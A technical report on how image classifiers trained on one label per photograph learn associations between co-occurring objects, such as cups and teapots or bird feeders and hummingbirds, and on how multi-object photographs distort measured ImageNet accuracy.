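When the network detects neither a teapot nor a cup, the odds of "teapot" against "dog" are 140 to 990, or about 1 to 7. When it detects a cup but no teapot, they are 60 to 10, or 6 to 1. The cup multiplies the odds by 42 because 30% of the photographs labelled "teapot" contain a cup and only 1% of those labelled "dog" do. This raises the logit for "teapot" by about 3.7 relative to the logit for "dog".

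When the network does detect a teapot, a cup lowers the probability of "teapot" from 1.00 to 0.75, because some photographs with both objects have the label "cup". So the cup is evidence for "teapot" over a third class such as "dog", but it shifts probability from "teapot" to "cup" when both objects are in view. A last layer with fixed weights can produce both effects if the cup feature has a positive weight for "teapot" relative to "dog" and a larger one for "cup".

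The bottom two rows show why we have to specify what a score is compared with. The cup makes "teapot" far more likely than "dog", but it also halves the probability of "teapot", from 0.12 to 0.06, because "cup" gets 93% of the total. A test of the probability of "teapot" alone would find that the cup counts against it. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the loss fixes only the differences between logits, and a rise in the teapot logit means little unless we know how the others changed.

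If the "cup" class and its 1,000 photographs were removed from the collection, the probability of "teapot" would be 60 in 70, or 86%, when the network detected a cup but no teapot. An object that often stands beside teapots but has no class of its own can therefore be enough to make the network answer "teapot".

The 920 photographs of cups with the label "cup" don't remove the association, because each pushes the teapot score down only by the probability that "teapot" still has, which is 0.06. Together with the 10 photographs of dogs, they push it down by about 56. The 60 photographs with a missed teapot each push it up by 0.94, which also comes to about 56. Once the weights for "cup" are large enough to classify the cup photographs correctly, little error remains in those photographs to correct the weights for "teapot".

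The share of teapots missed hardly affects the strength of the association. If the detector missed 5% instead of 20%, the odds would be 35 to 990 without a cup and 15 to 10 with one, again a factor of 42. With a better detector, the cup decides the outcome in fewer photographs, but it changes the odds in those by just as much.

Cropping has the same effect as missed teapots, even with a perfect detector. If 8% of the crops remove the teapot and leave everything else, the odds of "teapot" against "dog" when no teapot is visible are 56 to 990 without a cup and 24 to 10 with one. Recognising teapots better can't help, because these crops don't contain one.

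### A separate probability for each class

With softmax, raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the other classes, so an obvious remedy is to replace it with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This turns each logit z into a probability between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits, so "teapot" and "cup" can both be close to 1. The loss is a sum of yes-or-no losses, one per class: −log p_k for a class the label marks as present and −log(1 − p_k) for a class it marks as absent.

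A single label doesn't mark any class as absent, so whoever trains the classifier has to decide how to treat the other 999 classes. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) examines the options. Leaving the unnamed classes out of the loss fails, because the network can then get a perfect score by answering yes to every class for every picture. The simplest alternative is to count every unnamed class as absent. Nearly all of these assumptions are correct, since few classes appear in any one photograph, but the cup on the tea table becomes a false negative, an object that is present but marked as absent.

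The gradient for each logit is again p_k − y_k, now with the sigmoid probability. With logits of 5, 4 and 4, the sigmoid gives 0.99 to "teapot" and 0.98 to the other two, so the gradient is about −0.01 for "teapot" and 0.98 for "cup". Since the network is already sure of the teapot, the step hardly adds the cup's features to the weights for "teapot". But it pushes "cup" down almost as hard as possible, precisely because the network has correctly recognised the cup. *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (2022) calls this over-suppression of confident positive predictions. (A network trained with sigmoids would have different logits, so the numbers show only how each loss reacts to a confident answer.)

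After enough training, the sigmoid outputs settle at the same values as the softmax outputs. Each class now has its own yes-or-no problem. Of the 400 photographs with both objects, 300 are labeled "teapot" and 100 are labeled "cup", so the best outputs are 0.75 for "teapot" and 0.25 for "cup". *Loss Functions for Top-k Error* (2015) derives the corresponding logit, the logarithm of the odds that the class is the label: 1.1 for "teapot" and −1.1 for "cup". The sigmoid doesn't require the two outputs to add up to one, but they do because each photograph has exactly one label.

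*Multilabel reductions* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2019) analyses what several common losses recover when a photograph can have more than one correct label. For the 400 photographs with a teapot and a cup, its results give the following ideal outputs.

| Loss | Trained on the one original label | Trained on both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | teapot 0.75, cup 0.25 | teapot 0.50, cup 0.50 |
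| Sigmoid | teapot 0.75, cup 0.25 | teapot 1.00, cup 1.00 |

A classifier outputs the probability that each object is present only if it uses sigmoids and is trained on complete labels. With softmax, the probabilities shrink as a scene gets more crowded, even if the labels are complete. Menon and colleagues point out that if all L labels certainly apply, each gets a probability of 1/L, which could be mistaken for a sign that none is relevant.

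The sigmoid fails on single labels because the labels lack the necessary information. If a quarter of a group of similar photographs are labeled "cup", all of them may contain a cup that was named a quarter of the time, or only a quarter may contain a cup, which was named every time. Both cases produce the same labels and therefore the same trained network. Telling them apart requires knowing how often a cup is named when it is present, and no choice of loss can supply that information.

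Reweighting the loss does not solve this either. Cole and colleagues also try reducing the weight of each assumed absence to 1/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes, so that all the absences together count as much as the one named class. If a class is the label in a share q of similar photographs, its best output becomes q/(q + (1 − q)/(L − 1)). With 1,000 classes, the output for "cup" rises from 0.25 to 0.997. But the classes keep the same order, and a class that is the label in 1% of such photographs also rises, to 0.91, whether it is always present but rarely named or rarely present.

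Verelst and colleagues' experiments on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with several labels each, fit this account. They trained a network with one label per photograph, picked at random from the correct ones, and counted all the others as absent. The network gave low scores and tended to predict a single class per image, whereas the same network trained on all the labels gave high scores to several classes. They report an average of 2.9 labels per photograph, so a random pick keeps a given object's label about one time in three. The ideal output for each object would therefore be around a third, which would look much like the low scores they found.

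Sigmoids also change how an association appears in the scores. In the three-class example, a sigmoid logit for "teapot" measures "teapot" against all other labels together, rather than against "dog". When the network detects no teapot, adding a cup lowers this logit from −2.0 to −2.7, because most photographs with a cup have the label "cup". The output for "teapot" is still six times the output for "dog". So if a softmax network and a sigmoid network have learned the same label probabilities, a researcher who measures only the raw teapot score could find a positive effect in the first and a negative effect in the second.

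### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that the network has enough data to learn the shares in each group, and that it can't do better by memorising. With few photographs, the shares are unreliable. The 10 dogs with a cup could easily have been 5 or 15, which would make the odds with a cup 12 to 1 or 4 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. A large network trained for long enough can also memorise each training photograph by incidental details, such as the pattern of a tablecloth, and give its label a probability near 1. The network's outputs on new photographs then need not match any share.

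ImageNet-1k training reaches this point. Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the usual softmax loss and got 76.9% top-1 accuracy after 270 passes through the data, but only 75.9% after 900. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on incomplete labels, which found that networks first learn the named objects and only later learn to treat the unnamed ones as absent. The ideal outputs therefore better describe a network stopped in time than one trained for as long as possible.

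The calculation also assumes that photographs with a teapot and a cup are labelled "teapot" three times out of four in new data as well as in the training set. If another team collected the test photographs and half of them were labelled "cup", 0.75 would be too high, and the network would have no information with which to correct it. ImageNet-1k's own validation set came from the same searches and the same kind of voting as its training set, so a network that has learned this labelling habit scores higher on it.

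Beyer and colleagues found signs of such a habit when they compared networks with a random pick from each photograph's ReaL labels. For photographs labelled "desktop computer", the random pick would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Two of the strongest networks of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, and even the much older VGG16 reached 60.0%. So the networks had learned something about which correct label ImageNet-1k tends to use. It isn't clear from these figures whether they relied on the combination of objects or on something else, such as the size of the computer or its place in the picture. A real network's habit can depend on all of these, so the 0.75 is best read as an average over photographs that the network would partly tell apart.

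The last assumption is that detection is imperfect, and only the cup's positive effect depends on it. If the network found every teapot and training used whole photographs, it would never detect a cup without a teapot in a photograph labelled "teapot", so a cup would not make "teapot" more likely relative to "dog". The fall from 1.00 to 0.75 would remain, because it comes from the labels and occurs when the network has found both objects.

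The factor of 42 also holds only if the network is equally likely to miss a teapot with or without a cup beside it. If cups stand in front of teapots and hide them, the network might miss 120 of the 300 teapots that have a cup beside them and only 80 of the other 700. That is still 20% overall, but the odds of "teapot" against "dog" are now 80 to 990 without a cup and 120 to 10 with one, so the cup multiplies the odds by almost 150.

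## Evidence of learned associations inside trained networks

A classifier has learned to associate two objects if the presence of one changes its score for the other while the other stays fixed. The direct test is to add or remove a cup in a photograph of a teapot, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the teapot scores. Much of the published evidence comes from less direct tests, which leave room for other explanations.

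The test requires making the same edit to photographs with and without a teapot, and a third class for comparison. In the invented collection of teapots, cups and dogs, when the network detected no teapot, a cup lowered the probability of "teapot" but made "teapot" far more likely relative to "dog". The test should therefore measure the difference between two logits, such as teapot minus dog.

Pasting a cup into a photo can test whether cups raise a network's "teapot" score, but the edit also covers part of the photo and leaves an unnatural edge. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size, such as a tennis ball, shows how much of the change comes from the editing. A cup could also raise the score because its handle and glaze resemble a teapot's. To separate resemblance from association, researchers can repeat the test with a tray, which often appears with a teapot but looks nothing like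 one, and with a glazed vase, which looks a little like a teapot but rarely appears with one. If the tray raises the score and the vase doesn't, the network has learned which objects appear together.

Even then, the cause could be the photographs rather than the labels. To show that the single labels are the cause, a researcher would have to train the same network on the same photographs with labels for every object and find a weaker effect.

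### Wrong answers and similar classes

Counts of wrong answers are the weakest evidence of learned associations. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) studied the confusion matrices of publicly available ImageNet networks, which are tables of how often a network gives each answer for photographs with each label. When the classes were reordered to put similar ones side by side, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as animals and plants and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If errors were random and the blocks equally large, only about half would fall within a block.

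Less than 2% of all errors confuse an artefact with a natural object, so a network that gets a cup wrong nearly always names another artefact. A learned association between cups and coffeepots would produce such errors, but so would their resemblance. The figure is more informative about objects that appear together when one is an artefact and the other is natural. Muzzles often share photographs with German shepherds, for example, and mistaking one label for the other would fall within that 2%.

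Alsallakh and colleagues also looked at the pairs of classes that networks confused most often, and traced many of the confusions to overlapping classes. A coffee mug is a kind of cup, for example, and a monitor is part of a desktop computer. They estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes. The monitor and the desktop computer are also the best-measured case of co-occurrence, but confusion between them is weak evidence of a learned association. A network that answers "monitor" for a photograph labelled "desktop computer" may have named the monitor because it is nearly always in view.

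Other studies of errors have the same difficulty. *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?* (2017) examines the failures of a network with an error rate of 3.29% and finds photographs that "monitor", "desktop computer", "computer keyboard" and "notebook" all seem to fit. *What does a platypus look like?* (2022), which tests a model that matches pictures with text, notes that many of the pairs the model confuses are objects likely to appear in the same image. People also miss the label in this way. When Tsipras and colleagues asked people to choose the main object, their answer matched the ImageNet label on only about 80% of the photographs, although the label was among the choices.

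Alsallakh and colleagues came a little closer to a removal test by turning the validation photographs grey and running GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, on them again. Its results for fruits, vegetables and dishes fell by 60, 43 and 67 points, and it mostly gave these photographs labels from other groups, including tableware, cookware and containers. Removing the colour had weakened the evidence for the food but left the bowl under it intact. However, "bowl" is a correct label for a photograph that contains one, and the network may have recognised the bowl without any help from the food. Other wrong labels, such as fungi and fishes, look more like cases of resemblance.

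Measures of similarity between classes are also ambiguous evidence of a learned association. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (2020) uses the correlation between two classes' scores over many photographs. This measure includes correct answers as well as errors, and it doesn't require labelled photographs. However, a photograph of a cup and a teapot can give both classes high scores even if the network recognises each object only from its own pixels.

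Another measure compares the weights in the last layer. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) treats each class's list of weights as a point and finds that related classes lie close together in many different networks. They could be close because the objects look alike or because they appear in the same photographs. A network could also have learned a strong association between two objects whose weights are quite dissimilar. Suppose the "teapot" weights are 4 for spouts and 1 for cup rims, the "cup" weights are 0 and 4, and the "dog" weights are 0 and −1. The cosine similarity of "teapot" and "cup", which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles, is only 0.24. Yet a cup rim with the value 1 raises the teapot logit by 2 relative to the dog logit, which multiplies the odds of "teapot" over "dog" by about 7.

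### Images synthesised for a class

Researchers can keep a trained network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels of an artificial image until the network gives it a high score for a chosen class. The resulting image shows some of the things that raise the score.

The best-known example is a set of images that Google researchers synthesised for the class "dumbbell" and published in 2015. The dumbbells had human arms attached. High confusion counts can result from two objects looking alike, or from the network correctly naming a second object in the image. Neither explains the arms, because arms don't look like dumbbells and ImageNet-1k has no class for them.

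We can't tell from these images how much the arms matter. The procedure searches an enormous number of possible pictures for one with a high score, and the one it finds may depend on features that add very little to the score of an ordinary photograph. We also can't tell whether an arm without a dumbbell would be enough for a high score.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, made a more controlled version. They started from a plain grey image, allowed only a small total change to the pixels, and strengthened one part of a class's score at a time. For one part of the "hummingbird" score, the result shows a bird feeder and no hummingbird. They used an adversarially robust network, which is trained to keep its answers stable when someone changes the pixels slightly to fool it. With an ordinary network, the same procedure gives meaningless noise.

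### Features that respond to something other than the object

A logit is a weighted sum of features, so one can also check which features contribute most to a class and what they respond to. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this with the features in the second-to-last layer of a robust network. They took the five most important features for each class and showed people the five photographs that activated each feature most, with a heatmap of where it responded. They called a feature core if it responded to the object itself, and spurious if it responded to a separate object or to the background.

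*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends this to all 1,000 classes. People judged 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs core and 630 spurious. The spurious pairs belong to 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five features were spurious. A further check tested whether features responded to the same thing in other photographs that activated them strongly, beyond the first five. The original description held for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones.

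The Salient ImageNet website shows workers' judgements for the cup class, which has four core features and one spurious one. Feature 156, the second most important for the class, counts as core because four of five workers said that it focused on the main object. The fifth chose "separate object" and explained that the third photograph was not of a cup. This worker seems to have been objecting to the photograph, so a vote for "separate object" does not always mean that the feature responds to an object that appears alongside the labelled one. The spurious feature isn't necessarily a teapot detector, since "spurious" covers any other object and the background.

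These counts show that features that respond outside the object contribute to many classes' scores. It is less certain that what the heatmap highlights causes the response, since a feature can be active at the saucer's position because of the cup above it.

Singla and Feizi conclude that several popular networks rely heavily on spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues doubt that this line of work supports that conclusion. Its tests add noise to either the core regions or the spurious ones, and the networks' performance did not differ significantly between the two. This could mean that the networks depend on the surroundings about as much as on the object, or that noise anywhere in a picture disturbs a network, whatever features it normally uses.

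Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each photograph had one scene label and no object labels. They compared the responses of the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer with object outlines from a separate program, and found units that matched 51 kinds of object. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although the labels only included scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit's response distinguished airliners and warplanes from other images with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

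They then forced selected units to output zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With these four units off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units off, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they repeated the 20-unit test for each of the 365 scenes, accuracy at telling that scene from the others fell to an average of 53.0%.

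So a network trained on one label per photograph can develop detectors for objects that no label names, and its answers depend on them. An association between cups and teapots would require both the detectors and this dependence. But snow is part of a ski resort, as a wheel is part of a car, so the experiment doesn't show the network making a mistake. The experiment also leaves the object in the picture and removes only a detector, which may respond to several things.

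### Cropping the other objects away

Volkov and colleagues also used their boxes to cut each object out of its photograph and test whether networks still recognised it. On average, each of the 96,051 tight crops covers a third of its photograph. EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, gives a correct answer for 91.4% of the whole photographs but about 58% of the tight crops.

They also made wider crops by leaving out boxes that overlap and expanding each remaining box in all four directions until it met another box. This gave 38,628 crops that contain exactly one marked object and cover 82% of the photograph on average. EVA-02 classifies 77.8% of them correctly.

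Volkov and colleagues summarise the result as a loss of up to 33% when scene context is removed. The scoring also changes, which weakens the evidence that networks rely on the surroundings. For a whole photograph with several objects, any valid label counts as correct, but the answer for a crop must match the label of its one box. EVA-02's answer for a whole multi-label photograph matches the largest object 58.8% of the time, the second largest 32.7% and the fifth largest 10.0%. Choosing the object in advance therefore lowers the score even without cropping.

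The crops also include many small objects. If only the largest box in each photograph counts, EVA-02 classifies 80.6% of the tight crops correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining crops must then be only about 35%, so these account for most of the fall to 58%. A small object blurs when its crop is enlarged to the network's input size, and the network rarely saw such blurred images in training. Volkov and colleagues suggest that this kind of training is why supervised networks lose more accuracy than the large language models that accept images. Gemma 4, one of these models, falls from 75.4% to 59.7%.

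Their results are also evidence that single labels do not cause the whole fall. DINOv3 learned its features without any labels, and the researchers classified each picture by finding the pictures with the most similar features. Its score falls 32.4 points, from 87.8% to 55.4%, nearly as much as EVA-02's. The score of EfficientNetV2, which was trained on labels, falls by only 24.6 points.

The wider crops reduce the problem of size, but some of them remove no context. When a photograph has only one box, nothing stops the box from expanding, so the "crop" is the whole photograph. EVA-02's 77.8% therefore averages over photographs that the crop leaves unchanged and others that it changes a great deal. If two thirds of the wider crops were whole photographs, and EVA-02 got 91.5% of them right, as it does for single-label photographs in general, it would get only about half of the others right.

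Leaving out overlapping boxes also excludes many of the most relevant scenes, such as a cup in front of a teapot. Because the annotators skipped minor objects, a crop with one marked teapot can still contain an unmarked spoon or saucer.

For photographs with several labels, the effect seems to go in the opposite direction, with the network more likely to name an object once the others are removed. If cropping doesn't improve the results for single-label photographs, EVA-02 must get at least 60% of the largest crops from multi-label photographs right, compared with 58.8% when it sees the whole scene. The true figure is probably higher, because tight crops should make single-label photographs harder to classify. The three-class example predicts this effect when the teapot is clearly visible, because a cup with its own class takes some of the probability.

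A person would also need some of the lost context to identify the object. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, one labelled "sunscreen" and the other probably showing body paint at a festival. Only the beach, the bikini and the sun hat in the first suggest which is which. A network that uses them has learned an association, but a person who saw only a close crop of the skin would also have to guess.

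### Photographs of the partner object alone

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that show the partner without the object, rather than cropping the partner away. They call a feature harmful if it alone is enough to make a network predict a class whose object is absent. This is a stricter standard than a change in score, because the association has to determine the predicted class.

To find candidates, they multiplied each feature by its weight for a class, which gives the feature's contribution to that class's logit. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which long lists of numbers vary, on the contributions for all the training photographs of the class. This splits the logit into

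- logit of class k = constant + sum of α_l over all components l

where α_l is the amount that component l adds for a given photograph. One component for "hummingbird" is high when a bird feeder is present. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Together that is the same 30% as the invented share of teapots with a cup, and Neuhaus and colleagues report that hummingbird feeders appear in no other class.

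For each class, a researcher looked at the ten components whose synthesised images got the highest probability for the class. They marked a component as spurious if its synthesised image and the five training photographs that activated it most strongly showed something other than the object, and the heatmaps were consistent with this. This took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

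They then searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs from outside ImageNet, for pictures with the feature but without the object. For each of the classes "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala", they took the pictures that the robust network had assigned to the class and went through the 625 with the strongest response. Between 77 and 179 of these did not show the object, yet all four networks in the test assigned them to the class. The networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They classified feeders as hummingbirds even when there were bees on them, although ImageNet-1k has a class for bees.

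These are real photographs, so editing can't explain the answers. A feeder doesn't look much like a hummingbird, and eucalyptus leaves look nothing like a koala, which makes these results much better evidence of association than confusions between cups and pots. The results also fit the three-class example, where a cup alone was enough for the answer "teapot" once cups had no class of their own. ImageNet-1k likewise has no class for bird feeders.

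For the same reason, the method is poorly suited to finding associations between two ImageNet-1k classes. Given an image of a cup alone, a network should predict "cup", even if the cup raises the score for "teapot" much more than the score for "dog". Finding few such pairs among the 322 features would therefore not show that they are rare. Many of the features are also parts of the scene rather than distinct objects, such as the forest behind a mountain bike or the houses and river around a gondola.

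The search doesn't show how often networks label a photograph of a feeder alone "hummingbird" either. To measure this dependence in other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues assembled Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. They accepted a photograph only if at least two of the four networks predicted the class, so the collection excludes photographs of feeders that only one network or none labeled "hummingbird". "Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes, so the collection includes 75 photographs without a dumbbell that at least two networks labeled "dumbbell".

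A network's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability for the class to a random validation photograph labelled with that class than to a random photograph of the feature alone. A network that did not rely on the feature should score close to 1. ResNet-50 scores 0.851 on average, so in about 15% of comparisons it gives the photograph of the feature alone the higher probability. ResNet-101, which was not used to choose the photographs, scores lower, at 0.748. VOLO-D5 scores 0.882, the highest of the listed networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

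Networks that first learned from ImageNet-21k do better. This larger collection has more than 20,000 classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus.

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Giving the partner object its own class would help in this way, because the probability that went to "hummingbird" can go to "bird feeder". The slight loss after further training on ImageNet-1k, which has no bird feeder class, is also consistent with this explanation. But ImageNet-21k also has far more photographs. EfficientNet-B5 improves from 0.829 to 0.924 when its training includes photographs from JFT-300M, another large collection, so extra data or a different training method may explain much of the gain.

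Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the association inside the network. They subtracted the positive part of each spurious component from the logit and left the rest alone:

- new logit = old logit − sum of max(α_l, 0) over the spurious components

For the robust network, this raised the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered top-1 accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, because the standard cropping of the test photographs often cuts out the labeled object, such as the balance beam or the puck. The gain was smaller for other networks, possibly because components found in one network match only part of what another has learned. ResNet-50's score rose from 0.851 to 0.860, with no loss of accuracy.

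The lists of spurious features are far from complete. Singla and Feizi's earlier work reports no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird" and "dumbbell". One reason is that they looked at single features, and the robust network has only 2,048 of these for 1,000 classes, so one feature often serves several purposes.

### Changing what surrounds the object

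Experiments that keep the object and change its surroundings come closest to testing for learned associations as this report defines them. *How Far Is Too Far?* changes the background. It introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, a set of images that pair objects with backgrounds at varying semantic distances, and finds that recognition declines steadily as the distance grows. It calculates this distance from the last-layer weights of ten networks, including ResNet-50 and several transformers.

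This measure makes some decline likely, because features that raise the score for one class tend to raise it for other classes with similar weights. A background from a nearby class will therefore usually support the object's score. The result still shows that the surroundings affect recognition when the object stays the same. But replacing the background changes the whole scene, so the effect can't be attributed to a particular partner object.

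Neuhaus and colleagues made the opposite edit, adding the partner's features to photographs without the object. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add only the spurious features of a chosen class, and the network's prediction changed to that class. This shows more directly than the search for existing photographs that the added features cause the new prediction. However, the edits were optimised to raise the class's score, as the synthesised dumbbells were, so an ordinary bird feeder pasted into the same garden might have a weaker effect.

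The clearest results on distinct objects come from MS-COCO, where each photograph has labels for several objects. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) first counts how often each pair of objects appears together. For many categories, more than 60% of the photographs with the object also contain a particular second object. Some of these associations hold in both directions, as with the computer mouse, keyboard and monitor, or the spoon, fork and cup. Others hold in only one direction, as with skateboards, which usually appear with a person even though most people in the collection have no skateboard.

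The study then compares a classifier's scores for a category on images of the object without its usual context and images of the context without the object. For the categories with strong partners, the context alone usually scores higher. For example, a desk with a keyboard and monitor would score higher for "mouse" than a mouse on its own. The same classifiers reach high average precision on ordinary test photographs, where the mouse and its partners nearly always appear together.

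MS-COCO has labels for keyboards and monitors as well as mice, so missing labels can't explain the learned association between them. Frequent co-occurrence was enough to produce it. So if adding or removing cups strongly changes an ImageNet classifier's score for "teapot", labeling every object in the training images might not remove that effect.

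## Effects on predictions and on measured accuracy

When a photograph of several objects has only one label, a classifier's measured accuracy can be too low, because correct answers such as "cup" for the tea table count as errors. It can also be too high, because the answer "teapot" counts as correct even if the network hasn't recognised the teapot. The network may give that answer because of the cups, or because the ImageNet-1k label for such scenes is usually "teapot".

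Any-label accuracy removes most of the unfair errors because it accepts any class in the photograph's label set. It still counts a "teapot" answer as correct whenever a teapot is in the picture, even if the answer depends on the cups.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Tsipras and colleagues tested 28 networks, from AlexNet, a 2012 network with a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%, to EfficientNet-B7, with 84.6%. Top-1 accuracy was about 10 points lower on multi-object photographs for all of them. The gap almost disappeared under any-label accuracy. Since about a fifth of the photographs in their sample show several objects, the gap lowers a network's overall top-1 accuracy by about two points.

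Two percentage points of error are a small share of AlexNet's errors but a large share of a strong network's. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 networks by cause. They first set aside answers that were correct because two classes overlap, such as "tusker" for an African elephant. They then checked the remaining answers against fuller label sets, so "barn" counted as correct for a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn. Missing labels explained up to 60% of top-1 errors. The share was higher for artefacts than for organisms, and it rose with the accuracy of the network.

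The 60% is the top of the range, and it seems to include photographs whose original label was wrong. We can separate the two causes for EVA-02 using the figures from Volkov and colleagues. EVA-02 matches the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114 photographs that show an object from at least one ImageNet-1k class, which leaves about 4,170 errors. For about 1,400 of these, the new annotators rejected the original label and accepted EVA-02's answer.

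The available counts give only an upper limit on how many of EVA-02's errors name a second valid object. EVA-02 matches the original label on about 43,940 photographs. At most 29,580 of these have a single label in the new annotations, and at most 970 have several labels but a wrong original one. So at least 13,390 have several labels and a valid original one. There are 15,279 such photographs in total, and EVA-02 gives a valid answer on 14,770 of them. It therefore names a different valid class on at most about 1,380, or a third of its errors.

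Volkov and colleagues also report any-label accuracy separately for photographs with one label and photographs with several. The table includes three large language models that accept images (GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL) and SigLIP 2, which matches pictures with text.

| Model | One label | Several labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.8% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 89.7% | 87.7% |
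| DINOv3 | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 74.5% | 75.6% |

The strongest supervised networks do about equally well on both groups, as Tsipras and colleagues found for older ones. But the gap depends on the label set. Volkov and colleagues also scored EVA-02 on the earlier label sets, and the difference between the two groups ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of eight.

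| Label set | One label | Several labels | One label, original valid | Several labels, original valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 92.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 96.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 82.9% | 91.1% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 91.5% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 96.7% |

The 82.9% comes mostly from 1,327 single-object photographs for which the crowd workers chose a different label from the original. EVA-02's prediction matches the workers' label on only 16% of these, probably in large part because untrained workers confuse dog breeds. If we count only photographs whose original label the annotators accepted, the four gaps shrink to between 0.2 and 2.6 points. ReaL's gap is the largest, perhaps because its single-label group includes the photographs that people didn't review, which are easy.

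Under any-label accuracy, a photograph with five labels has five correct answers, so a model can score as well on crowded photographs as on simpler ones even if the crowded ones are harder. EVA-02 scores 90.7% on photographs with two labels and 92.3% on those with six or more. DINOv3 falls from 89.0% with one label to 82.5% with five. Volkov and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the many small objects in crowded scenes, which offset the advantage of more correct answers.

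### Predicting which correct label ImageNet uses

A random pick from a photograph's ReaL labels stands for a network that recognises every object but knows nothing about how ImageNet-1k got its labels. Beyer and colleagues call it an unbiased oracle. For a class with n photographs, where photograph i has r_i ReaL labels including the original one, its expected accuracy is

- oracle accuracy = (1/n) × (sum of 1/r_i over the n photographs)

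The table adds four classes to the earlier comparison on "desktop computer". In that comparison, the oracle's score corresponds to between three and four labels in a typical photograph. Noisy Student and Assemble-ResNet152 are the two strong networks from 2020.

| Original label | Oracle | Noisy Student | Assemble-ResNet152 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
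| Convertible | 73.0% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 70.5% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 72.0% |

VGG16 scores below the oracle on three of the classes because it often fails to recognise the objects, whereas the oracle never does. It still scores twice as high as the oracle on "desktop computer".

Beyer and colleagues treat the oracle's score on a class as the highest possible without a bias in the labels. This is true on average over classes but not for each class separately. Suppose 100 photographs each show a teapot and a cup, and coin tosses label 50 of them "teapot" and 50 "cup". The oracle gets about 25 right in each group. A network that always answers "teapot" gets all 50 photographs labelled "teapot" right and none of those labelled "cup". It beats the oracle on "teapot" by about 50 percentage points,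 although the labels contain no pattern to exploit and both get about 50 of the 100 photographs right overall.

So 71.1% on "desktop computer" could come from a fixed preference for that answer, which would also cause errors on photographs labelled "monitor" or "desk". Ruling this out requires the results for those classes too. Beyer and colleagues compared the networks with the oracle on all 253 classes whose photographs often have several labels. They ranked the class accuracies from lowest to highest, and the curves of the best networks lay above the oracle's. Preferences between two of these classes would roughly cancel out. But the 253 exclude animals that are hard to tell apart, so a network that always prefers "muzzle" to "German shepherd" may gain accuracy on a class in the comparison while losing it on an excluded one. The list also includes near-synonyms such as "bathtub" and "tub",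 where the network predicts which name ImageNet-1k uses for a single object.

The limit calculated above for EVA-02 avoids this problem because it covers every class. On multi-label photographs with a valid original label, EVA-02 gives that label at least 88% of the time. A random choice among the valid labels would match it about 39% of the time, judging by the number of labels per photograph. So something in the pictures makes the original label predictable, even though the new annotators also accept the others.

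Object size partly explains how often EVA-02 predicts the original label, but the model names the largest object in only 58.8% of multi-label photographs. Training on ImageNet-1k labels does not explain all of it either. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gives the original label in at least 61% of the photographs. Only 81% of its answers are valid, so at least three quarters of its valid answers are the original label. GPT-5.4 may have seen ImageNet photographs and labels in training, but its results suggest that the original label often names the object that a viewer with no special knowledge of ImageNet would name.

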